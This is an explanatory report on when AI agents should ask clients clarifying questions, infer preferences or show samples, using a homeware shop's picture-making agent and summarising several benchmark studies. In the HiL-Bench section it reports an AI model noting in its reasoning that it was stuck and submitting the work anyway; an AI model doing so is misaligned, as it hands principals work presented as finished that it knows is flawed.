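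Architects were more willing than the others to let clients help shape the design, perhaps because their clients will use the building. The shop's owner is only partly like those clients, since the owner decides which pictures to publish but customers are the audience for them.

### Letting a language model choose the questions

The chat in Aalborg had to work through a fixed list, but an earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), let a model make up its own questions. In this approach, called generative active task elicitation, GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question. A second prompt uses the finished conversation to predict what the person would decide in new cases.

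The researchers tested three kinds of question from the model: open ones, yes-or-no ones, and invented examples for the person to judge. The 388 participants had five minutes each to convey which articles they would read, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than these paragraphs in all three areas, although the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. The model's questions beat the paragraphs on final accuracy in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when speed counted too.

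For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs people wrote were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or ".co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". A shop owner could likewise write that every background must be wood and then approve one in slate.

### How Hahn and colleagues' agent asks about a picture

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to pictures in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024). Their agent turns a request into a "belief graph", which lists what the picture might contain, what each thing might look like and how the things relate. Each entry has a probability and an importance score. If a user asks for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the agent might give a 35% chance that the picture includes a fork, although the user never mentioned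 one.

The simplest version of the agent scores each possible question by multiplying importance by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is:

> score = importance × entropy
>
> entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), where each p is the probability of one possible answer

For a picture of a pot, with made-up numbers, the agent might calculate:

| What the agent doesn't know | Its beliefs | Entropy | Importance | Score |
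|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pot have a lid? | 50% yes, 50% no | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| What colour is the cloth? | Four colours, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Is the glaze matt or glossy? | 90% matt, 10% glossy | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

The agent asks about the lid because the lid matters more than the cloth, even though the agent is less certain about the cloth. A language model writes the question, offers likely answers and leaves room for a different one. The agent then combines the reply with the original request into a longer prompt and rebuilds the graph from that prompt.

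This rule fails when the agent is confidently wrong. If it is 99% sure that the pot has a lid, the score drops to 0.07 and the agent won't ask. The user can still catch the mistake, because the agent displays the graph and lets the user edit it directly. The owner would see "lid: 99%" and change it to zero.

Hahn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing questions. The first uses the score above. In the second, a language model is given the graph and the conversation and writes a question. In the third, the model is given only the conversation and some principles, such as reducing uncertainty and keeping questions easy to answer. A simulated user with a detailed description of a target picture answered 15 questions. The table shows how well the final picture matched that description, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two general collections of pictures and for DesignBench, a set of 30 artistic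 scenes.

| How the agent chose questions | COCO | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.298 | 0.371 | 0.353 |
| Importance × entropy | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.685 |
| Language model with the graph | 0.663 | 0.570 | 0.855 |
| Language model with principles | 0.775 | 0.662 | 0.955 |

Asking questions helped a great deal, but the agent that chose its questions without using the graph did best. The agent that used the graph relied too heavily on the graph's importance scores, which were sometimes wrong. The best agent's questions were harder to answer, though, because it tended to ask open questions or several things at once, such as what colour and shape a cake was and whether it was on a plate or a stand.

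People also ranked the four pictures for each target. They placed the one made without questions first for style in 3% to 16% of cases, depending on the collection, and first for content in 13% to 22%. By chance, it would be first in 25%, so the advantage of asking questions was modest for content.

The simulated user could answer every question because it had a full description of the target picture. The shop's owner could also answer questions about lids, but has no such description of a lived-in table. In a separate survey of 143 people who regularly generate images, 91% thought clarifying questions could help them, but they were judging the idea and hadn't used the agent.

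### Asking with pictures

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users answer by choosing a picture. This system also picks a feature that is both uncertain and important, but then generates a picture for each option, keeping the image generator's other settings the same so that the pictures differ mainly in that feature. The user clicks on one, or chooses "Other" and describes something else.

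The first test of the system used 29 professional design tasks with simulated users. Similarity to the target picture rose from 0.47 with no questions to 0.60 when a language model chose the questions freely, and to 0.61 with the calculated choice. Most of the gain therefore came from asking questions, however they were chosen. For business cards, the language model's free choice scored higher than the calculated choice, 0.58 to 0.50.

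Wen and colleagues then recruited 128 people to make pictures of their own choosing. Those who used the system gave their pictures 19.8% higher ratings for matching what they had in mind than those who wrote their own prompts, and did not report a higher workload. This is better evidence for the shop than the simulations are, because real people judged pictures they wanted, though not for a business.

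*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray, 2026) combines a language model's questions with a statistical method for choosing among them. In simulations, the combination gave investors better recommendations after only a few exchanges. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) addresses the earlier problem of whether a subjective description is specific enough to act on. The owner's "lived-in" probably isn't, and an agent should notice that before it generates pictures.

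### Asking designers while they work

Questions can also come at the moment of a decision, when the reason is still fresh. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ClearFairy*, built an assistant for people designing web pages in the program Figma. The designer talks while working, and ClearFairy records the speech, the actions and pictures of the page. It then works in four steps:

1. It groups related remarks and actions into single decisions, such as making a button stand out.
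2. A language model judges whether the designer has given a good reason. A good reason refers to the situation, draws on a principle or past experience, or compares alternatives.
3. If the reason is weak or missing, ClearFairy places a question on that part of the page. The designer can answer when it suits them.
4. Once it has some answers, it also suggests a likely reason, which the designer can accept, add to or reject.

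Twelve professional designers each worked on two web pages for up to half an hour per page, one with ClearFairy and one while only thinking aloud. They gave good reasons for 83% of their decisions with ClearFairy and 14% without it. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the model that decided when to ask questions also graded the answers. In an earlier check, its grades matched human grades about 80% of the time.

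The designers accepted 61% of the suggested reasons unchanged, added to another 24% and rejected 15%. Accepting a plausible reason doesn't prove it was the real one, as the stocking study showed, but a designer's own additions are better evidence than a click on "Correct".

Son and colleagues then tested whether the reasons help an AI system. A language model predicted each designer's next decision from recorded decisions and reasons, from decisions alone, and with no recorded information. The designers then chose the prediction closest to what they would do. Out of five cases, they chose the prediction based on decisions and reasons 3.33 times on average, the one based on decisions alone 0.67 times, and the one with no recorded information once. In this small test, the recorded decisions were of little use without the reasons.

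In a second trial, an agent designed buttons, sections and whole pages directly in Figma. Style guidelines drawn from the designers' decisions and reasons changed the size, colour and layout of its work. For example, when one designer had used colour to emphasise certain text, the agent did the same. Its pages also contained more of the necessary elements than when it had only the task description, although they were often still incomplete. Son and colleagues report these as observations, without scores. They didn't compare the guidelines with ordinary ones, so the benefit may come from having any guidelines at all.

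ClearFairy questions the person making the work, but the shop's agent could instead question the owner when the owner edits a picture. If the owner crops a jug more tightly, the agent could ask in a note on the crop, "Is this to show the glaze or to hide the table edge?" The client record should then state whether the owner wrote the reason or accepted one the agent suggested.

### Whether questions burden clients or steer them

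Clients hire someone partly to avoid making every decision themselves, so asking them questions could hand that work back. One mock client in Aalborg complained that the questionnaire pushed much of the workload onto the client. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, found that repeating a request helps little. In their study, 12 people learned, wrote and planned using AI-generated web interfaces that contained questions, sketches and alternatives. They responded to 24% of these prompts the first time, but to only 13% to 15% of those that reappeared after being ignored.

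But answering questions does not always feel like extra work. Li and colleagues' participants found answering the model's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. The designers using ClearFairy reported no significant increase in workload, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small increase. In Kim and colleagues' study, people welcomed the prompts they ignored (3.97 out of 5) about as much as those they used (3.98). Some said that seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they already had.

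All these people were study participants, and most of the comparisons were with tasks that themselves take effort, such as writing a prompt or explaining a design aloud. An owner who normally writes "same as last month, list attached" would notice the extra work of answering even two questions. That work is therefore easier to justify at the start of a relationship, which fits the Aalborg designers' view that the questionnaire suited new clients. Later, whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how serious a wrong guess would be.

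There is less evidence on steering. Li and colleagues looked for it by comparing people who had answered the model's questions with people who had written a paragraph. The two groups gave similar answers to the test cases. This counts against a general push in one direction, but individuals could still have shifted in opposite directions. The study used only text, and a picture may leave a stronger impression.

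Kim and colleagues' results give more reason for concern. People reported that 63% of their preferences had emerged when they saw the prompt and weren't already on their minds. The prompts may have uncovered existing standards or created new ones. In an earlier study with ten people, one participant said that after seeing a finished design, "nothing better comes to mind". Another said that shadows and rounded corners made a design look finished, so he didn't think to change it, as he would have with plain boxes.

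The agent can reduce the risk by asking an open question before it shows any options, and by using rough sketches while the owner is still deciding. It can also offer a few of the choices again later. If the owner picks the brighter children's plate, the agent could show the same two plates a fortnight later among other pictures, in the opposite order. A different answer would suggest the first one depended on how the agent had asked, or that the owner still hasn't decided. The same answer would be more reassuring, although the first choice could still have shaped the second.

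## Deciding whether to ask, infer or show a sample

In May the homeware shop sends the agent a list of 40 plant pots, a product the shop has never sold before. Some shops photograph plant pots on their own, and others add props such as a trowel or a watering can. The agent estimates from the client record that there is a 30% chance this owner wants props. It can act on its best guess and leave props out, it can ask the owner, or it can make two samples of one pot, with and without props, and let the owner pick.

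### The value of an answer

The agent should ask when an answer would prevent more expected loss than the question costs. Expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of the mistake. The value of information is the amount by which an answer reduces it:

> value of information = expected loss without the answer − expected loss with the answer

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to AI agents in *LHAW*. They note that a question interrupts someone and holds up the work until the reply comes, and that asking too many wears down trust.

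*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, describes an assistant that read a person's email and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule a meeting. The assistant used thresholds to choose its response. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the person when it was in between, and started scheduling when it was high.

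For the plant pots, suppose that redoing all 40 pictures costs 200, or 5 each, in a unit that counts the owner's time as well as the agent's. A question costs 10. The owner answers it correctly only 80% of the time, because it is hard to imagine pictures that don't exist yet. Two samples cost 15, and the owner judges them correctly 95% of the time. The expected costs are:

> infer: 0.30 × 200 = 60
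>
> ask: 10 + 0.20 × 200 = 50
>
> show two samples: 15 + 0.05 × 200 = 25

The agent should show samples. If the shop had ordered a single picture, a mistake would cost only 5:

> infer: 0.30 × 5 = 1.5
>
> ask: 10 + 0.20 × 5 = 11
>
> show two samples: 15 + 0.05 × 5 = 15.25

In that case the agent should just make the picture. With these numbers, inferring the client's standards costs the same as showing samples for an order of 12 pictures, and showing samples is cheaper for larger orders.

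Asking in words is never the cheapest option here, but it would be for a plain fact, such as whether the pots ship with saucers. The owner will answer that correctly perhaps 99% of the time, so asking costs 10 + 0.01 × 200 = 12, which is less than the samples alone cost.

An answer is also useful only if it could change the agent's plan. If the owner's answers are right 80% of the time, a yes to props raises the chance that the shop wants them from 30% to 63%, and the agent should add them. If the answers were right only 65% of the time, a yes would raise the chance to 44%. The agent would still leave the props out, so asking would interrupt the owner without changing the plan.

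This calculation fails when the agent is confidently wrong, as does the score that Hahn and colleagues' agent used to choose questions. An agent that put the chance of props at 5% would expect to lose only 10 by guessing and would skip the samples, but its real expected loss would still be 60.

### Why reuse doesn't simply multiply the value

The shop will probably sell more plant pots, with 12 monthly batches ahead, but being able to reuse an answer from May may not make asking more valuable. If the agent guesses wrong in May, the owner will send the pictures back. If the agent understands why, it will get the next 11 batches right anyway. The mistake then causes a loss of 200 only once, so the expected loss is 60 in total, not 60 for each batch.

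Reuse matters when mistakes can survive a correction. CIPHER, the system that learns from edits, often explained an edit wrongly, and a busy owner may also put up with a fault for months. Suppose each wrong batch teaches the agent the rule only half the time. A wrong start then leads to about two wrong batches on average (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the expected costs are:

| | One batch | Twelve batches, if each correction works half the time | Twelve batches, if no correction ever works |
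|---|---|---|---|
| Infer | 60 | 120 | 720 |
| Ask | 50 | 90 | 490 |
| Show two samples | 25 | 35 | 135 |

The samples save 35 on one batch and 85 over the year. The yearly saving would be 585, the figure from simple multiplication, only if the agent never learned from its mistakes. Even 85 may be too high, because the owner's taste could change during the year.

The agent can also put off asking. If the shop orders a picture of one plant pot in May and pictures of 40 in June, the agent can deliver the May picture without asking, at an expected loss of 1.5, and learn from the owner's response. Asking early helps most when a standard covers many products and the agent would otherwise finish several batches before hearing back.

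### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI developers give their models written guidance on this choice and let them weigh the options. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It tells them to look for the most plausible reading of a request, "neither too literally nor too liberally". It also tells them to meet "background desiderata", unstated standards that the user may not mention even when asked about final goals. For example, someone who wants help with a program probably doesn't want the model to switch to another programming language.

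Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". But they list asking more than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". They also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions "as appropriate". It gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. An earlier version had a guideline called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the blogger thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI lets context or a user's history override a guideline implicitly, so if an owner has ignored the agent's last ten questions, the agent could arguably treat that as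 an instruction to ask fewer.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves, but control side effects, prefer steps they can undo and avoid bad surprises. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention clarifying questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree that a model should infer ordinary details and save its questions for important ones. Anthropic puts more weight on how unclear the request is, and OpenAI on what would happen if the model guessed wrong. The value of information depends on both. Neither company says how unsure a model should be before it asks, and both admit that their models don't always behave as described.

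OpenAI's advice to state assumptions gives the agent a fourth option. It could write, "I'll leave props out unless I hear from you by Tuesday." Suppose reading this costs the owner 2, and the owner corrects a wrong assumption half the time. The expected cost is 2 + 0.30 × 0.50 × 200 = 32, which is lower than for asking and slightly higher than for showing samples. But the note has to arrive before the agent makes the pictures, because a note sent with the finished batch can only help the owner work out what went wrong.

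### How often agents notice that something is missing

An agent can decide whether to ask a question only if it suspects that it lacks something. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks, such as writing a sales report or setting permissions for a folder. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs.

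Huang and colleagues checked separately whether agents finished the work and whether they followed the rules, including any rules they were never given. The table shows the results for missing information.

| Missing from the task | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
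| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without the rules finished as often as agents with full instructions, but never did what the task required. A client who left out the rules would receive all 40 pictures on time and reject them. The agents failed every time partly because the tasks included tools likely to lead them to break the rules. No people tried the same tasks, so it is unclear how many would have asked about the missing rules.

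In three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in about one in ten of the runs with vague or missing information. In the fourth they asked in 27%. Nobody answered these questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average on the complete task:

> estimated gain = average of (success with full information − observed success), counting runs without a question as zero

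By this estimate, answers would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. The estimated gain in following the rules implies that agents asked in only about 5% of the runs where the rules were missing. An agent can carry on without noticing that it lacks a rule, whereas it has to stop if it doesn't know what to make. Most of the shop's unstated standards are more like missing rules than missing goals.

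Agents are just as unlikely to ask about preferences. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Three junior researchers had put 176 questions to such an agent, then improved the questions after seeing the answers. Compared with the improved versions, the original questions most often lacked limits such as a period or place (45%), exact terms (37%), or preferences about the answer (33%). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three collections, and gave three agents both the original and the shortened questions.

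Removing everything at once cut the agents' scores by 26% to 65%. The cited documents supported the agents' claims about as well as before, but the reports often answered a different question. For example, when "a fungus" replaced the name of one species, an agent began to discuss mushrooms as well, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Similarly, the shop could get a beautiful picture in the wrong style.

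No agent asked for clarification in more than 18% of runs under any condition, or in more than 2% when only preferences were missing. Removing preferences also lowered the scores least, but that probably wouldn't hold for the shop, because the grading mostly measured what a report covered, whereas a client may reject a picture over a preference.

Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, their scores fell further than those of agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice only the more serious gaps, so stating an assumption may not have caused the larger losses. Still, stating assumptions didn't keep their scores from falling, and nobody had a chance to correct the assumptions before the agent wrote the report.

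### What agents do when someone can answer

Even when someone is ready to answer questions, agents fail to find out most of what they need to know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks, 1,131 in all. The gaps were missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". A simulated person supplied the needed information only when the agent asked about one of the gaps. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

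| Model | Database tasks: told everything | Database tasks: has to ask | Software tasks: told everything | Software tasks: has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

To score the questions themselves, Trinh and colleagues combine recall, the share of gaps the agent resolved, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant:

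> Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks. The GPT models rarely asked and usually acted on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 saw the problem more often, but in 45% of its failures in one category, it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and handed in the work anyway.

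Asking everything before starting wouldn't have solved this. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions from the database task's description alone, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, the agent may not discover that a jug's pattern disappears in light from the left until it has made the first picture.

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents take the cost of a question into account. They removed details from tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then sorted these by whether agents always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably worked out what was missing. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. Across 300 runs, it behaved as follows:

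| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked a busy user fewer than half as many questions as it asked a waiting user, but kept about two thirds of the gain. Agents also asked less when they could work out the missing detail themselves. They therefore have some sense of when a question is worthwhile, and the shop could use this by saying in the brief how much the owner minds interruptions.

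Asking more questions didn't always help more. On the same set of tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but having a user to ask raised the share of tasks solved by 32 percentage points for both. Claude's gain per question was more than twice GPT-5.2's.

Vague wording seemed to cause particular trouble. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about phrases such as "an appropriate color", whereas they might notice if the detail was missing. The word "natural" in the shop's brief could mislead an agent in the same way.

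### When an answer comes too late

Even a good question may not help if the agent asks it late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks and gave agents the missing information at a chosen point, whether or not they would have asked for it. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. The columns from 10% to 90% show how much of the job the agent had done when it received the information.

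| What was missing | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, such as which file, in tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, in code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early helped agents a great deal, but learning it after the midpoint didn't help. In code repair, late information was still much better than none. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than never asking. In a third set of tasks, agents mostly failed regardless of what they knew, so timing made little difference. Each group has only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

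When agents decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its 100, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in its 100 sessions.

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of timing by how much work already depends on the missing information:

> value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of work already committed)

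For the plant pots, the value of showing samples falls steadily as the agent makes more pictures, because each picture is a separate piece of work. At the start, two samples would be worth 50, because they would cut the expected loss from 60 to 10. After 20 pictures, they would be worth 25, still more than the 15 they cost. After 28, they would only break even. So the agent should show its first two pictures as samples before making the rest.

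### What carries over to creative work

Most of these tests used tasks with one correct result and a simulated user who knew it. Trinh and colleagues included only gaps with a single objective answer, and Pu and colleagues left out requests with several valid interpretations. Creative briefs contain many such requests, and the owner may not know which interpretation they want until they see the pictures. Asking in words will therefore probably help the shop less than it helped these agents. This is a reason to show samples more often, though none of the tests let agents do so.

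The tests also make guessing look worse than it would be for a regular client. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that no agent could fill by guessing or searching, but an agent with a year of a client's approved work can use it to fill many gaps. A wrong guess about a picture is also easier to undo than the deletion of a file. Most of these tests predate stronger models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

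Agents that finish coding jobs without noticing what is missing seem likely to do the same with creative work, because nothing about the habit is specific to code. A picture without the right light looks finished, just as the work in AM-Bench did. To guard against this, the agent can check each new product against the headings in the client record, such as light, props and approver, and mark any heading with no evidence. For the plant pots, "props" would be empty, so the agent would at least know that it was guessing about them. Developers can also train models to recognise such gaps.

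### Standards the agent should raise openly

The agent should sometimes ask about a standard that it can infer with near certainty, because the pattern it has found may affect other people and the client may never have chosen it. The value of information rule counts only the client's losses, so it gives no reason to mention a pattern that the client will happily accept.

Suppose the shop's approved pictures make its mugs look about a third larger than they are, because the photographer worked close to the table with a wide lens. The agent could easily learn this as the shop's usual camera angle. Customers would then get smaller mugs than they expected, and the owner may not find out until people start returning them.

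Every hand that holds a cup in the approved scenes may have light skin, perhaps because the photographer used their own hands or an image generator produced light skin by default. If the agent turns this accident into a rule, it will show only light-skinned hands in hundreds of pictures a year.

The shop's gift cards might also look very much like the work of a living illustrator. If the shop commissioned the originals, it doesn't necessarily have permission to generate more in the same style. The law on copying a style differs between countries and is often unclear. The illustrator could lose work to the imitations even if they are legal.

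An agent has good reason to defer to the client. The client knows the customers, is responsible for the shop and has the right to choose its look. The agent has only some of the relevant information and may mistake a deliberate choice for an oversight. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect "reasonable product decisions without requiring justification" and not to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical advice. Similarly, OpenAI wants its model to write a business plan for a tobacco company when a user asks for one, without first demanding an ethical justification.

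But an agent can defer to a client only on choices the client has made. If the owner has never noticed that all the hands look alike, the owner hasn't made a choice about them, and an agent that keeps quiet makes it for the owner. The customers and the illustrator also have no say in the brief. An owner may be glad to hear about the mugs from the agent before a customer mentions them.

Both sides leave room for the agent to speak up briefly and then respect the answer. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude can voice concerns about a request but should still do the work the way the user wants. For the hands, the agent could write, "All the hands in last year's pictures have light skin. Was that deliberate, or shall I vary them?" It should ask once, before it makes the batch, and store the reply in the client record. It shouldn't vary the hands without asking, because that would also take the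 decision away from the owner.

Asking the owner isn't enough for the mugs and the gift cards, because the owner can't consent to misleading pictures on customers' behalf or give away an illustrator's rights. For the mugs, the agent can offer a picture that includes a hand or a teaspoon for scale. If the owner insists on the misleading version, the agent should openly decline to make it. Askell and Carlsmith also don't want Claude to help anyone violate intellectual property rights, so the agent can design the gift cards in an original style until the owner confirms that the shop has permission.

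## Training models to judge what a client wants

Agents rarely notice that a brief leaves something out, and telling them they may ask questions doesn't solve the problem. When Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a small language model that choice in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear requests and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Training can do better, and in the first three methods below, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, as Mehri and colleagues' note-writing models did.

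An agent needs to learn three skills: noticing that something is missing from a brief, asking a question that recovers it, and predicting one client's verdict on a piece of work. It can have one of these skills without the others. For example, an agent might notice that the brief for the plant pots doesn't mention props, but then ask "Could you tell me more?" and learn nothing. The owner judges the lived-in scenes by eye, so for those the agent has to predict the owner's verdict.

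### Rewarding a useful question at the right time

Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, rewards each of the first two skills separately. Their main test uses questions about companies' financial tables. For example, a user might ask for an amount without giving the year when the table covers 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year.

To teach the model when to ask, CIGAsk adds a fixed bonus or penalty:

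| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

To teach it what to ask, CIGAsk measures how much the user's reply helps:

> usefulness = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

If the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 60%, the usefulness of the model's question is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague request for more context usually makes the user repeat their own question, so its usefulness is almost zero. The full reward is the score for the final answer, plus the bonus, plus 0.3 times the usefulness of each question the model asks.

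A copy of the model that training leaves unchanged estimates these probabilities. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions instead, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's wording matches the right answer. The table compares versions of one model with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
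|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| May choose to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitates example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the timing bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the usefulness reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The model rarely asks questions when trained without the timing bonus. Without the usefulness reward, it still asks often, but its answers after asking are worse. Even the full version asks many unnecessary questions. Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so about three in five of the requests it asked about were probably clear. The same training worked better on another model, Gemma 2, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones.

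To use CIGAsk, a developer must specify in advance which requests are ambiguous and what the right answer is. Both are hard to specify for the homeware shop, where every brief is somewhat ambiguous and many different pictures would be acceptable.

### Comparing a question with carrying on

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, avoid labelling requests by measuring what a question does to the finished job. Their method starts several runs from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent asks a chosen question, and in others it carries on as it normally would:

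> value of the question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

An agent that carries on without asking a question can still ask questions later, so the question's value is only what it adds compared with carrying on. Suppose a simulated client accepts an average of 36 out of 40 plant-pot pictures when the agent asks about props first, and 28 when it carries on. The question is worth eight accepted pictures, before subtracting a penalty for asking. A question about napkin colours would also reveal something about the client, but it would be worth nothing if the pots stand on bare wood.

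From these runs, the agent learns to choose questions and use the answers, and a smaller model, the controller, learns to predict the value of each possible question. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

An agent gains more from asking questions as it gets better at using the answers, and less as it gets better at guessing. Stopping the controller's training early lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

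CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its tests, though its lead varied greatly. These five used a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Test | Untrained model | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel choices that depend on the user's preferences | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Recognising vague instructions | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Answering requests with missing information | 38.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
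| Retail customer service | 20.9% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecoms customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The travel test most resembles the shop's problem, because success depends on what one person prefers. The researchers also tried choosing practice questions by how much the answers revealed about the user. In the airline and telecoms tests, this method did worse than choosing questions without guidance. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the job.

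CLEAT has to repeat the same job from the same starting point. A real client couldn't start over each time, because the owner would remember the first batch of plant pots when the second arrived. This kind of training therefore needs a simulated client.

### Ranking gaps before asking about them

Running a whole job to score each question also takes a lot of computation. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) developed a reward for software repairs that takes less. They first hid different kinds of information in bug reports from a coding agent, and its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

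Information about the error itself, such as the message on the screen, was the most important. Software version details ranked third, although only 3% of the vague reports in the study lacked them. The information people omit most often is therefore not always the most important. The exact ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

They then looked at which questions a user could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. A user can look up the answer to "Which Python version?" but may be unable to make the judgment needed to answer "What is the optimal version?" For the shop, "Do the pots ship with saucers?" is answerable, while "What makes a scene look lived in?" mostly isn't.

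The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

> reward = (new + specific + answerable + important) / 4

The first three scores are the share of questions that ask for something the report doesn't already contain, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and the share that the user can answer. The fourth weights each question by the importance of the information it seeks. A judge model checks the scores in this order, and a set that fails a check gets no reward. The order matters because without the first check, the model being trained could raise its answerability score by asking questions the report already answers, which are easy for users.

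The trained model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters. It wrote questions for 250 incomplete bug reports, and the same coding agent attempted every repair:

| What the coding agent received | Repairs that worked | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete report | 22.4% | 0 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to CLARITI's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Answers to CLARITI's, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
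| Answers to CLARITI's, trained without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| The complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three repairs, so its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Answerability mattered most, since the questions barely helped without it. Users could answer only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

A developer could rank a shop's standards the same way, by hiding one at a time from an agent that knows the others and counting the extra rejections. Light from the left might rank high on importance but low on answerability, so the reward would lead the agent to ask about things like saucers instead.

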